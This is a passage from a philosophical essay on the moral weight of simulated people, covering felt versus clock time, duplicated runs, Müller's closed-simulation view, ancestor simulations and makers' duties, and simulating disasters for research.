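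The other common reply is to ignore chances below some threshold. Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, writing about AI systems, use one in a thousand as an example of a chance too large to neglect. Any exact figure will be somewhat arbitrary, and a threshold can have bad results when someone takes many small risks. An engineer who ignored every one-in-a-million fault in a reactor with thousands of parts would overlook a much larger combined risk. Still, we may need some threshold to prevent anyone from controlling our decisions by naming a large enough number.

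Neither reply gives a reason to dismiss a 10 per cent chance. A demolition crew would stop and look if it thought there was a 10 per cent chance that people were inside the building. If a simulated city has ten thousand inhabitants and there is a 10 per cent chance that they are conscious, the expected number of conscious inhabitants is a thousand. Anyone who leaves them out of the decision is treating that chance as zero. The calculation doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny chance by a huge number.

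## How simulated welfare compares: fast, copied and repeated lives

Even if we knew that simulated people are conscious and count as fully as anyone else, their operator could do things to their lives that nobody can do to ours. She could run a life at a thousand times normal speed, run it again from the beginning, or run it identically on a thousand machines at once. A fast, copied simulation of one unhappy person could contain as much misery as a million unhappy lives if speed and copying each multiply the suffering by a thousand, or only as much as one if neither does.

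### An hour of pain at a thousand times normal speed

In a simulation running at a thousand times normal speed, a man with a toothache goes through 1,000 hours of pain, or about 42 days, in one hour of the operator's time.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that computer clocks already tick millions of times faster than neurons fire. They expect humanlike digital minds to think at least thousands of times faster than we do, given enough hardware. They think felt time is the right measure of how much such a mind gains from a longer life, and cite Bostrom and Yudkowsky in support. Bostrom (2006), in *Desire, time and ethical weight*, applies the same measure to desires, so counting felt time doesn't require believing that only pleasure and pain matter.

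A thought experiment convinces many people that welfare depends on felt time. Mogensen sets it out in *Welfare and Felt Duration* and then tries to rebut the argument. Tiny probes record all activity in Simone's nervous system from birth to death. People then use the recording to simulate her life several times, at different speeds. One run finishes in under an hour and another takes decades. Every run carries out the same computations and produces the same experiences in the same order, so no Simone can tell how fast she is running. It seems to follow that all these lives feel equally good or bad to live, however long they take on the operator's clock.

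Measuring a simulated person's pain by clock time rather than felt time has the odd consequence that the operator could make a toothache a thousand times less bad by running the computer a thousand times faster. Slowing it to a thousandth of normal speed would make one felt hour of toothache a thousand times worse. The patient would notice no difference in either case.

Mogensen replies that nobody has explained what felt duration is in a way that makes it worth caring about. It can't just be a belief about how much time has passed, because a woman who was in pain for six minutes but always believes it was five is no better off for her mistake. So he looks at two theories of what felt duration might be.

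The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips try to explain why accidents seem to happen in slow motion. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour reported that the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, though it took a few seconds. On their theory, his thoughts were racing, so the world seemed slow by comparison. Mogensen finds this explanation of the feeling plausible, but he sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts outpace the events around him. The theory also fits simulated people awkwardly, because if the computer speeds up a whole village together, thoughts and events keep the same relative pace and nobody feels that time has slowed down.

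Carla Merino-Rajme proposes that experience is divided into frames, like those of a film, and that an event feels longer the more frames it takes up. There is some evidence for frames, since people watching a spinning disc in steady light sometimes see it turn backwards, as wheels do in films. But it isn't obvious why more frames should make a pain worse. A mind with continuous experience also seems possible. If it had only one long frame and we measured pain by counting frames, eight hours of pain would count as no worse for it than one second.

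The most general explanation Mogensen can find is that pain comes in short bursts separated by blanks, and that time feels slower when the bursts are closer together. More of each minute would then be painful. If each burst lasts *x* milliseconds and each blank lasts *y*, removing the blanks can multiply the pain by at most (*x* + *y*)/*x*. With bursts of 10 milliseconds and blanks of 40, the limit is 5. For the limit to reach 1,000, blanks would have to fill 99.9 per cent of our ordinary waking lives. Mogensen notes that even then, the pain would be worse only because it filled more clock time.

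His answer to the argument about Simone is that two experiences needn't be equally bad just because the person having them can't tell them apart. For example, a mind with almost no memory might feel one constant pain for a second, while another such mind feels the same pain for two seconds. If each instant *t* of the shorter pain is matched with the instant 2*t* of the longer one, every matched pair is exactly alike, yet the longer pain is surely worse. This is a good objection to inferring equal badness from indistinguishability, but a weaker one to counting felt time, because someone who counts felt time can agree that the second mind hurt for twice as long.

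Some defenders of felt time argue that timing makes no difference to a computed mind, because the mathematical model of a computer lists the machine's states in order but not how long each one lasts. Mogensen answers that the model is incomplete, since real experiences take time.

A better defence starts from how ordinary computers slow down. A commenter on Mogensen's forum post *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* noted that lowering a processor's clock speed lengthens the wait between steps but doesn't slow the signals themselves, and compared the wait to a spell of unconsciousness. If that is right, a slow Simone has the same moments of pain as a fast one, with longer blanks between them, so her life is no worse even if we measure pain in clock time. If her pain instead held steady during each wait, as a picture stays on a screen until it refreshes,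 then pausing the program for a fortnight during a toothache would leave her in pain for the whole fortnight, which is very hard to believe. For ordinary computers, then, it seems better to count steps than seconds. This leaves open what to say about a chip whose signals travel faster.

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) goes further, tentatively proposing that a computation always produces the same amount of experience when it is run in half the time. Mogensen is much less sure that such speed differences matter. In his forum post he gives a 10 to 30 per cent chance that animals differ in the rate of their experience in a way that matters morally, while the researcher Jason Schukraft had given 70 per cent. But even a low probability has a large effect at high speeds. Someone who gives a 20 per cent chance that felt time is the right measure, and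 80 per cent that clock time is, should count the fast toothache as 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 1, or about 201 hours of ordinary pain.

### The same life a thousand times

If Simone's simulation runs faster, there is still only one of her. Running her life on two machines at once seems to produce two of her, though some philosophers doubt this.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks how many experiences there are when two brains are in exactly the same state. Under the view he calls Duplication, there are two experiences that feel the same, while under Unification there is one experience supported by both brains. He defends Duplication mainly by its consequences. Suppose somebody is about to make an exact copy of a brain in agony. Under Unification the copy adds no pain, so avoiding pain gives nobody a reason not to make it.

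Unification has worse consequences if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks quite likely. Every possible state of a human brain would then almost certainly exist somewhere already, so under Unification nobody could add pain to the universe or remove it. He adds that Unification would undermine ordinary evidence. We believe that the background radiation left over from the Big Bang is about 2.7 kelvin because that is what we measure. In an infinite universe, some observers measure 3.1 by a freak error, but we can assume that we aren't among them because accurate readings are far more common. If identical experiences count only once, accurate readings are no more common than freak ones.

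To find out when one mind becomes two, Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wire that is running a conscious program:

1. Current flows along each wire as the program runs.
2. An engineer imagines a flat plane running lengthwise through every wire. No current happens to cross it.
3. She slides a thin sheet of insulation in where the plane was, through every wire and every other component.
4. She pulls the two halves of the machine apart and carries one of them far away.

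By the end there are two computers and, given Duplication, two minds. Neither imagining a plane nor carrying a machine away can create a mind, so the second mind must appear when the insulation is added. Before then, a blockage in the upper half of a wire would have diverted the current through the lower half. Afterwards, each half works independently. There are two minds because the halves could now behave differently, even though they don't.

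The insulation might also go in gradually. If the engineer insulates one component at a time, small pieces of the experience are duplicated first, and then larger ones. She might instead use leaky insulation everywhere, a case Bostrom explains with a single computer built from unreliable parts. Suppose that every logic gate in the machine merely tends to give the right output, and that by luck they all do so throughout one run. If the gates are 99 per cent reliable, it is natural to say that the program ran, but if they behave like coin tosses, the machine has only imitated the program by accident. Bostrom thinks there is no sharp line between these cases, so the amount of experience must shrink gradually as the gates get worse. A machine could then hold, say, 0.85 of a mind. Its pain would feel exactly the same, but there would be less of it, in the way that there is less pain when one person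 suffers than when two do.

This is another way to resist Chalmers's argument about Joe, whose neurons a surgeon replaces one by one. Red could still look fully vivid to Joe while the quantity of his experience dwindled, so he would not be wrong about how anything looks to him.

Fractional minds are hard to accept, and Bostrom allows that one might instead call it indeterminate whether the program ran. His account also makes the number of sufferers depend on engineering details. Aircraft often run the same calculation on several processors to catch errors. If three such processors ran a mind and compared results only at the end, there would be three minds on his account. If they pooled their results after every elementary operation, there would be only one, because no independent stretch of circuit would be large enough to support an experience.

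Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, draws the opposite lesson from divided wires. He thinks the difficulty of saying whether a computer is one copy or several makes it easier to believe that identical copies share one set of experiences. But his main question is what repeated lives are worth, which arises even if each run is a separate experience. In his thought experiment, Alice, Bob and others are 21 years old and terminally ill, and scientists can scan their brains in time to continue their lives as good simulated ones. The computers are sealed off from the world, and each repeat uses the same list of random numbers, so Alice's life goes identically every time. The scientists can run Alice's life *N* times or run *N* different people once each, in either case all at once or one after another.

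Kent sees no reason to care whether the runs happen together or in sequence. Repetition is harder. If one good life has value *V* and values simply add up, both options are worth *N* × *V*, and running Alice repeatedly is cheaper because it needs only one scan. He considers two ways of resisting that conclusion:

- **Replication inferiority:** *N* runs of Alice are worth less than *N* different people.
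- **Replication futility:** *N* runs of Alice are worth no more than one.

He is drawn to both. He might be happy if someone promised him an extra year of simulated life, but he would feel muted gratitude at best for an exact repeat of that year. Boredom, the usual explanation of diminishing value, doesn't apply here. People tire of oranges, but no Alice remembers an earlier run of her life, and nobody outside is watching. Fairness is another possible reason to value repeats less, since it seems unjust to give Alice a thousand lives while Bob gets none.

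Derek Parfit's work on personal identity helps less than one might expect. Parfit imagined a machine that destroys a person and builds two replicas, and argued that this is not like dying, because "Two does not equal zero." Kent notes that Parfit was much less clear about whether two equals one. Parfit mentioned that the replicas would together have twice as many years to live, yet concluded that division is about as good as ordinary survival.

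If exact repeats add nothing, near repeats can't add much. Kent imagines a second run in which a spot in Alice's field of vision is briefly a slightly different shade. It would be strange if that difference gave the run the full value of a new life. So instructions for an AI to create as many good lives as possible, counting identical ones once, would also have to specify how different two lives must be for both to count. Kent points out that any such rule may also apply outside computers. It might imply that two worker ants are too alike to count separately, or even that some sets of similar human lives are worth less than others.

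These lives are all good, and replication futility is much less believable for bad ones. It implies that an operator who had tortured Alice once could torture her in the same way a thousand more times without making anything worse. But the Alice in the last run is in pain, and it doesn't help her that an earlier Alice was in the same pain. Someone who values variety or fairness might still prefer a thousand different happy people to a thousand happy Alices, but neither value is a reason to discount repeated agony. Bostrom and Shulman are probably right that two runs of a program contain "twice as much" experience as one, at least when the experience is suffering.

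### Müller's simulated guinea pig

*Law without law* (Müller 2019) uses an unusual theory of physics to reach a very different conclusion. The theory starts with the state of a single observer, rather than with a world that contains observers, as most theories do. This state is a string of bits that records everything she perceives and remembers. Her next experience is a matter of chance, but an experience is more likely if a simpler computer program could generate it from her present state. An orderly outside world then emerges as a pattern in her experiences.

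Müller's example is Alice, a simulated guinea pig who is happily eating cabbage. The operator's program is about to put her through a painful medical procedure. In Müller's theory, the probability that the program will move to the painful state can differ from the probability that Alice herself will experience pain next. If Alice's state contains much less information than is needed to describe her world's laws and her location in it, then nothing in her state ties her to that world. The simulation may show a guinea pig in pain while Alice's own next experience is probably something else. Müller calls such a creature a "probabilistic zombie". It is not a philosophical zombie, because his theory makes no claims about consciousness and associates a first-person perspective with every state.

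Müller proves that the two probabilities almost certainly converge as an observer's string of bits grows, provided that she goes on living and never forgets anything, so for such an observer the condition is temporary. A simulated adult with decades of detailed memories would therefore be much less likely to be a zombie than a simple creature with a short past.

However, Müller thinks it is permissible for an operator to torture even a complex Alice if the simulation is closed, meaning that no information enters it from outside apart from the initial program and some random numbers. On this view, the computation in which Alice suffers exists mathematically whether or not anybody runs it. Running it displays her suffering without causing it, just as watching a war documentary doesn't harm the soldiers in it. If the operator talks to Alice or intervenes in her world, the simulation is open.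 What happens to her then depends partly on the operator's choices, so torturing her is wrong.

This excuses the operator too easily. Bostrom rejected Unification partly because it implied that nobody could add to the world's pain if the same pain already existed elsewhere, and Müller's defence of closed simulations has a similar form. The defence works only if abstract computations contain observers, and the fact that it would permit torture is a good reason to doubt that they do. In the 2026 revision of *Algorithmic Idealism I*, which reviews a later version of the theory, Sienicki warns against drawing ethical conclusions directly from the theory. A law about which states are likely to follow which doesn't determine who has moral status or what counts as welfare. Sienicki adds that even if the theory allows the inhabitants' experiences to continue in some way, it doesn't follow that shutting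 down their simulation is harmless.

### Minds that could feel more than ours

A faithful simulation of a human brain should have human pleasures and pains, but an operator might build other kinds of mind. Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways digital minds could get far more welfare than humans from the same resources. They call a mind that does so a "super-beneficiary" and distinguish it from a "super-patient", whose interests would count for more than a human's even if they were no stronger.

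Three of the nine ways are open to an ordinary simulated human. Software is quick to copy, it may be much cheaper to keep running than a body is to feed and house, and it can run fast. The other six mostly require a redesigned mind:

- It could spend more of its time in pleasure, because boredom and tolerance would not wear its pleasures down.
- It could feel pleasures more intense than any human brain can produce.
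- It could want things that are trivially easy to get, such as that at least fourteen stars exist.
- It could want things more strongly than any human does.
- It could have more of the goods that some philosophers value apart from how they feel, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement.
- It could be of a more efficient size. Much of the human brain processes detailed vision, yet blind people are just as aware as anyone else.

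The argument for more intense pleasures comes from evolution. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal or mating affects its reproduction as much per second. Natural selection therefore favoured extreme pain more than extreme pleasure, but an engineer could design a mind whose pleasures were as strong as our worst pains. Shulman and Bostrom add that misery beyond human experience might be possible too, which is more worrying for anyone running a bad world.

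Some of these claims are weaker than others. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum reply, objects that the paper seems to conflate one mind that outweighs a human with many minds that do so collectively. The objection is fair. A thousand modest copies may matter more in total than one person outside the simulation, but so may any thousand people, and this doesn't show that any one copy has more at stake than that person. Desire strength is also hard to compare between minds. As Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge, the standard theory of choice measures how strongly someone wants a thing only relative to the other things they want. It is also doubtful that a mind has an excellent life merely because one of its desires is satisfied, such as a desire for there to be fourteen stars.

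The possibility that simulated people could feel more intensely than we do is harder to dismiss, because nothing suggests that human brains have reached the limit of how much a mind can suffer. If a historian simulates a war with faithful copies of human brains, each inhabitant's suffering at any moment stays within the human range. If a designer populates the same war with newly invented minds, their suffering might exceed that range.

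### Lives that feel the same but may be worse

A simulated baker's life could feel exactly like an unsimulated baker's and still go worse, because she may be deceived about where she lives, an operator may own the computer she depends on, and everything around her may be artificial. According to hedonism, none of this makes her life worse unless it changes how she feels. But most philosophers say they would refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine, which suggests that welfare depends on more than how a life feels.

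Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to enter the experience machine. We want to do things, not just experience doing them, we want to be people of a certain kind, and we don't want to be confined to a world no deeper than people can make. Chalmers replies in *Reality+* that only some of this applies to a well-made virtual world, since a simulated baker really does choose when to open her shop and whether to forgive her brother. He concludes that life in a stable simulation can have most of what makes any life good, including friendship, achievement and knowledge of one's world.

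The remaining difference is that her world is artificial. Someone who has spent their whole life in a city has also lived mostly among things people made, and few of us would think that makes their life bad, even though some people value nature for itself.

Deception about other people is a more serious loss. Kent mentions the objection that a simulated person surrounded by imitation companions might have a life of no value, however happy she is. That seems too strong, since she would still have her music and her jokes, but she would lack nearly everything she thought she had in her marriage. Kent proposes simulating a whole community, so that her husband is as real as she is. This adds another good life if the world is happy, but it adds another victim if the world is suffering a plague. In that case a humane operator might prefer to leave the husband unconscious, even though his wife would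 still be deceived.

Dependence on an owner is harder to assess, because the owner may never use her power. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone with a private computer could imprison, copy or kill digital minds without anyone noticing, and suggest that society may need something like child protection services for them. This danger is a reason to regulate owners, but it is less clear that it makes a life worse if the owner never does any harm. On one old view of freedom it does, because a slave with a kind master is still a slave. An owner also can't avoid the problem by designing inhabitants who approve of their situation. Bostrom and Shulman say we should try not to create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation.

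If simulated lives are worse in these ways, we should subtract the loss from their welfare. For example, deception might lower a life from −3 to −4. Multiplying welfare by a discount, such as 0.8, would lower the welfare of good lives but raise that of bad ones. A life at −3 would become −2.4, as though being deceived had improved it.

### One bad life, counted four ways

The following example combines these disagreements. A simulated man has a miserable life that feels 40 years long. If he lived it once at normal speed, it would score −3, the same as each life in Wretched, and the score depends only on how his life feels. The operator runs it at 1,000 times normal speed, so it takes about a fortnight, and uses 1,000 machines that are identical at every step. The last column of the table assumes, as before, that each person saved outside would gain 10.

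| How to measure time | How to count identical runs | Total welfare | Lives saved outside that would balance it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt time | Every run | −3,000 | 300 |
| Felt time | All runs as one | −3 | 0.3 |
| Clock time | Every run | −3 | 0.3 |
| Clock time | All runs as one | −0.003 | 0.0003 |

The highest and lowest totals differ by a factor of a million, though everyone agrees about what the man feels at each moment. If deception takes another point off each life, the first total becomes −4,000 and the operator would have to save 400 people. On Müller's view a closed run adds nothing, so the total is zero.

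An operator who can't decide between the four rows might give each a 25 per cent chance of being right. Her expected total is then about −750, and she would need to save 75 people to balance it. Nearly all of the total comes from the first row, so she can't treat the run as harmless unless she is almost certain that the first row is wrong.

She could also change the run to use one machine at normal speed. All four rows would then give −3, because felt time matches clock time and there are no copies, but she would have to wait 40 years for her results.

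## Simulating human history again, with its suffering

A civilisation with enough computing power could simulate every human life from the first humans onwards, including the famines, plagues and world wars. This would not make anyone outside the simulation safer, so if its makers can justify it at all, the justification has to come from the lives inside it.

### What a second history would take

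Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, calls a simulation of humanity's entire mental history an "ancestor simulation". He estimates the computation this would take by multiplying 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds a year, and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second for each brain. The product is roughly 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ operations, about ten times the range he prints, though he says that even an error of several orders of magnitude would hardly matter to his argument. He also cites an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations a second. At full capacity, such a computer would need at most about fifteen millionths of a second to simulate all of human history.

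Bostrom thinks the makers could save computation on the scenery by leaving out the Earth's interior, storing distant stars in compressed form and filling in microscopic detail only when somebody looked. They couldn't save much on the people, because most of the computation goes to simulating brains, which are also the part of the history that can suffer.

Dainton, in *Natural evil*, suggests that makers might simulate worlds for research, amusement or art, and that beings who aren't omniscient may only be able to learn how a complicated world develops by building it and watching. The forum post *Theodicy and the simulation hypothesis* predicts that human curiosity and the desire for entertainment will produce many simulations. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) adds two more possible motives: resurrecting the dead, and, for aliens, estimating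 how common other civilisations are. Since simulations would take so few resources, probably only scruples, laws or lack of interest would stop makers from running them.

### A possible ban

Bostrom's argument leaves three possibilities: almost every civilisation dies out before it can run ancestor simulations, almost none of those that can run them wants to, or we are almost certainly in a simulation ourselves. He speculates that the second might be true because advanced civilisations all come to recognise an ethical prohibition, given the suffering inside the simulations. But he doubts this, because from our present point of view "it is not clear that creating a human race ...", and we tend to think our own race's existence has great ethical value. He adds that moral agreement wouldn't be enough, since a civilisation would also have to be able to stop the members who ignored it.

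His doubt is reasonable, but the reason he gives is weaker than it looks. People can be glad of a result without approving of what produced it. A woman whose grandparents met in a refugee camp may be very glad they met and still not think the war was worth starting. Also, as far as we know, nobody knew in advance how our history would go. Each generation had children without knowing what was coming, whereas the makers of an ancestor simulation would know from historical records.

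Facal (2024) is more hopeful about simulators because humans have gradually extended moral concern to more kinds of being. He infers that potential simulators would most probably regard simulated people as moral subjects, and he treats the evil in our world as evidence that nobody is simulating us. Turchin and colleagues object that our descendants' scruples wouldn't constrain alien simulators, and that an infinite universe would contain many different approaches to simulation. Both arguments predict what simulators will do, but a moral prohibition on simulating suffering people could be correct even if many simulators broke it.

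A ban on creating simulated worlds would also prevent good ones. Dainton considers the objection that a benevolent God would never allow technology that could create virtual hells. He replies that the laws of nature already permit technologies that cause enormous suffering, and that most simulated people may well have enjoyable and fulfilling lives. This is a fair point about simulations in general, but it is less helpful to someone who has chosen to simulate our history.

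In *Reality+*, Chalmers asks when it is permissible to create a simulation, and thinks that even one with evolving plants would raise few ethical issues. For simulations with conscious inhabitants, he mentions a modest condition in his interview with the Future of Life Institute, that makers shouldn't indiscriminately create such people and turn them off. A maker who had thought hard about her reasons and let the history run to its end could meet that condition and still include every massacre.

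On the total view, the answer depends on how good human lives have been on average. Suppose every past life was either as good as the better lives in Split, the plague village, at 6, or as bad as the ruined ones, at −9. The second history would then add to the world's welfare if fewer than 40 per cent of people had ruined lives. Nobody knows the real share. On the simple version of the procreation asymmetry, the good lives don't count in the project's favour, so a share of 1 per cent, or a billion net-negative lives, would be enough to make the project wrong.

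### Makers and parents

Anyone who has a child risks creating a miserable life, and humanity as a whole, by continuing to have children, is practically certain to create many. If the asymmetry alone makes ancestor simulations wrong, then it may also be wrong to carry on the human race. Most people won't accept that, so if they still object to the simulation, they need some moral difference between making it and having children.

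In *Artificial Beings Worthy of Moral Consideration in Virtual Environments*, Gualeni (2020) thinks that creating such beings might be even more ethically problematic than becoming a parent, because software developers produce both the inhabitants and the world they will live in, while parents only help to produce a child. For example, a developer could delete the malaria parasite from a simulated world, but a mother in a malarial region can't choose to have her child in a world without malaria.

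The maker of a simulation also knows more than parents do about the lives they start. A couple who had a son in 1895 could expect him to grow old, but a maker who reruns that year knows that many of the boys born in it will be killed in the First World War, some of them at the Somme.

Parents also normally stay with their child. Bringing a helpless person into a dangerous world is acceptable partly because somebody will be there to look after him, and a maker who has committed to not intervening in history has ruled that out in advance. The comparison with parents gives some support to a maker who creates a world with ordinary risks, watches over it and helps when she can, but very little to one who reruns history faithfully.

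### "You would not have existed otherwise"

A maker could answer that she has wronged nobody, or at least nobody whose life is worth living. Suppose a simulated man called Tomas loses a leg in a war but still has a good life on the whole. He can't complain that the maker left him worse off, because he wouldn't have existed without the simulation. She also couldn't have given him a gentler history. Without the wars of earlier centuries, different couples would have met, or the same couples would have conceived in different months, and within a few generations the world would have held an entirely different set of people. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem, in which an act can seem wrong because of how somebody's life goes, even though that person would never have lived without it.

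Parfit's own response was that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off, even if each outcome would contain different people. So a maker who could choose a gentler history with the same number of people has a reason to choose it, though nobody in the harsher one has a personal complaint.

The non-identity defence applies only to the maker's choice of which history to simulate, not to how she treats people once they exist. If she stops a shell in the simulated year 1916, the soldier beneath it is the same man he was a second earlier, and he is better off. Her intervention could change only who is conceived afterwards. Throughout the simulation, then, she could help people who already exist without replacing them.

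Robert Nozick answered this kind of defence in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), using a couple much like the one in Schwitzgebel and Garza's example. The couple have reached a limit on family size and propose to have one more child, whom they will sacrifice at the age of three or twenty-three. Nozick argues that once a person exists, his creators may not do whatever they like to him as long as his life remains worth living. He has claims even against people who created him in order to violate those claims.

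Nozick's couple planned the killing before they conceived the child, but that doesn't excuse them. Likewise, a maker can't excuse a plague by saying that she included it in the design from the start. Wars are a little different, because the inhabitants do the killing. A maker who allows wars is more like parents who have a son knowing that a neighbour will murder him, and who could stop the neighbour but won't. Few people would think much better of those parents than of Nozick's couple.

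### Asking the inhabitants

Gualeni argues that every virtual environment built for human purposes will damage and frustrate any artificial beings in it that deserve moral consideration. Since developers can avoid this harm, for example by leaving such beings out, he concludes that including them is wrong. The argument goes too far if it applies to every frustration, since parents could also spare a child all frustration by not having the child. It is more convincing about worlds that exist only to serve somebody else, which are Gualeni's main concern. He also rejects designing inhabitants to enjoy their own subjection, which he compares to a lobotomy.

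He allows one exception, based on a contract. Artificial beings could take part in a virtual world if they knew what went on in it, decided for themselves whether to enter, and could leave when they liked.

Asking for consent first would work for a mind that already exists and is considering a job as an opponent in a tennis game. The people in a rerun of history don't exist before it starts, so nobody can ask them. If the maker later tells them the truth and offers them a way out, the simulation is no longer a copy of our past, because people in 1348 couldn't choose to leave the Black Death.

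Using volunteers might avoid part of the problem. Dainton imagines a 22nd-century history lesson in which a child spends a few hours as an ordinary person of the early 21st century, with no memory of her own life until the lesson ends. Visitors could fill a simulated past in the same way, and Dainton sees no obvious harm in a solitary simulation that someone enters voluntarily. But a volunteer who has forgotten that she volunteered can't change her mind, so she can't use the right to leave that Gualeni's contract includes. A few hours of this might be acceptable, but forty years as a galley slave would be much harder to defend, even if she had signed up for it. The makers would also need 100 billion volunteers, or fewer if some took several turns.

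### Excuses for not stepping in

Theologians have long asked why a good and all-powerful God would permit earthquakes and childhood cancer. Dainton answers that God may not have made our world directly. Technologically advanced beings may have made it as a simulation and chosen settings that allow such things, much as video game designers decide how violent a game will be. David Kyle Johnson had discussed this solution in 2011. According to Dainton, Johnson concluded that it was theists' best option but left them in a very unpalatable position, since it meant that programmers had most likely designed our universe.

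As Crummett describes it, the theory clears God of blame for apparently natural evils by attributing them to wrong actions by the people who create the simulation. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, compares it to an older reply on which demons with free will cause natural disasters. The simulation's creators take the place of the demons, so they will need their own excuses for the suffering they cause.

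The makers of a simulation might offer the excuse that they can't help the people in it. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, calls a maker pathetic if she couldn't even have given Hitler a heart attack. He thinks a world that contains billions of suffering people needs a good user interface, so that its maker can intervene.

High speed might make the excuse more believable. At a million times normal speed, the Second World War would last about three minutes of the maker's time, and she might be out of the room. But she chose the speed, and she could have written a program to watch for famines and stop them. Bostrom assumes that makers could track what every simulated person believes, and that if someone noticed an anomaly, they could edit that person's brain or go back a few seconds and run the scene again. A maker with those abilities could also use them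 to prevent a massacre.

Not knowing that people will suffer is a fair excuse for someone simulating an unfamiliar world, at least until she sees how it is going. Someone rerunning a past she has read about does not have that excuse.

A maker might also say that the suffering is necessary. Leibniz thought that ours was the best of all possible worlds, and Eleonore Stump has proposed that God allows each person only the suffering that gives them their best chance to flourish. Schwitzgebel doesn't find this at all likely when he thinks of a three-year-old dying slowly of Tay-Sachs disease. Some suffering also looks preventable. Dainton notes that cancer kills around 80,000 children a year but is rare in elephants, which have twenty copies of a tumour-suppressing gene, while humans have one. Anyone who could simulate a planet could easily give humans more copies.

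The maker of a simulation can appeal to freedom to excuse wars more easily than to excuse cancer, because blocking every cruel act would leave her people with fewer real choices. But a faithful rerun has to turn out as history did. If the inhabitants are free, they may choose not to invade Poland, and the simulation will no longer match our past. If she steers them back on course, she is partly responsible for the invasion.

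Unlike a parent or a general, the maker of a simulation can also compensate people after they die. Bostrom notes that simulated people could really have an afterlife, in another simulation or at another level of reality. The maker could copy everyone at the moment of death and give them a thousand good years. This would turn almost every net-negative life into a positive one, and it is probably the best thing she could do for them. But it wouldn't mean they had given her permission, just as a kidnapper who later pays his victim a fortune has still kidnapped her, even though she may be better off.

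Schwitzgebel concludes that makers who could intervene but don't are cruel, or at best grossly irresponsible. He seems to be right about the makers of a faithful rerun of history. They could reply, correctly, that intervening would spoil the experiment, but the inhabitants gain nothing from its accuracy. The harm could be justified only by a benefit to other people, who here would gain only knowledge or entertainment.

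### Whether a guilty maker makes the suffering worse

Schwitzgebel hopes that we aren't simulated, partly because he worries that our world might then be small or brief, and partly because he thinks the same suffering is worse if somebody is responsible for it. In the same way, it is worse for a child to die through murder or neglect than in an unforeseeable accident. He thinks the makers of a simulated world owe benevolence to the people in it.

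Suppose two identical villages have the same fever. One was made by someone who could cure the fever but doesn't bother. Nobody made the other, and nobody could have cured its fever. The children in both feel exactly the same, so according to hedonism neither village is worse for the people in it. Other views of welfare leave more room for Schwitzgebel's claim. Chalmers gives the Future of Life Institute the example of someone who dies happy without ever learning that their partner was unfaithful, and thinks most people would judge that life less good than one with a faithful partner. The neglected children might be worse off in a similar way, because someone who owes them care is ignoring them.

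Whether someone is to blame for a death can't make a very large difference to how bad it is. Suppose a rescuer can prevent either one murder or two accidental drownings, and all three victims have equally much to lose. Presumably most people would tell her to prevent the drownings. If so, one death that someone is to blame for is less bad than two accidental deaths.

This extra badness hardly matters for a maker who is still deciding whether to create a world. A driver about to run somebody over has a strong reason to brake, whether or not being killed by a car is worse than being killed by a falling branch. Likewise, the maker's responsibility gives her a reason to prevent all of the suffering in her world, no matter how much worse her guilt would make it.

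Having a maker, even a bad one, also has an advantage. Schwitzgebel would rather that our world rested on "a large, stable rock". A rock is more dependable, but a neglectful maker might change her mind and start curing people's illnesses, which a rock can't do.

### Switching off the worst pain

Alexey Turchin has suggested a compromise: makers could run the history but switch off people's experience during intense pain. A soldier with a shattered leg would still scream while the surgeon sawed, but he would be a philosophical zombie, feeling nothing, until the pain would have eased. Afterwards he would remember the agony as if he had felt it.

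Bostrom's 2003 paper mentions a related idea that he calls farfetched. Makers might skip the painful parts of people's lives and fill the gaps with false memories, so perhaps there is no suffering in the world and every memory of it is an illusion. He points out that you can take this seriously only when you aren't suffering. Similarly, anyone in severe pain today can be sure that our own makers, if we have any, either don't use Turchin's switch or have set it very high.

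It isn't clear that the switch could work. If Chalmers is right that the same functional organisation always brings the same experience, the soldier can't lose his experience while his simulated brain carries on as before. The makers would have to replace the brain with something simpler, such as a script that makes him scream, and Bostrom doubts it is obvious that anything could behave just like a person without being conscious. According to integrated information theory, moving the soldier's brain program from brain-like hardware to an ordinary computer during the operation might be enough. But if that theory is false, he might still feel the whole amputation. The makers couldn't find out by asking him, because he would give the same answer either way.

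If the switch worked, it would improve many lives greatly. Take a life with 7 points of good in it and 10 of bad, for a total of −3. If 6 of the bad points come from hours of extreme pain, the switch raises the total to 3. It would do nothing about bereavement, hunger that never becomes agony, or forty years of work that somebody hated, and it wouldn't give more years to people who died young. The makers could set the threshold low enough to cover this suffering too, but then some people would be unconscious for most of their lives, and an enslaved man, for example, might be conscious for only a few hours a week.

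A historian watching from outside would lose very little, because the switch doesn't change what anyone does. Every letter, battle and election would come out the same. She could therefore leave experience off for the entire run and still have her history, and there would be no one in it she could wrong. If she wants conscious people in it, she must have some other reason, and the best one would be that their lives are good for them. It is hard to see why someone with that reason would make them live through a period with as much suffering as the fourteenth century.

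## Simulating disasters to learn how to prevent them

A researcher who simulates a nuclear war has a better justification for the suffering in the simulation than a historian who reruns the fourteenth century, because what she learns might prevent a war in her own world. The historian may also learn a great deal, but nobody outside the simulation lives longer because of it.

### What researchers could run

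Saad suggests estimating how likely nuclear war is by simulating many variations of the 21st century and counting how many include one. Researchers could use the same method to estimate how often a climate catastrophe leads to a world war or a pandemic. They can't get these frequencies from history, because there has been only one 21st century and it isn't over. They could also test precautions in the simulations and see how an enemy might respond to them.

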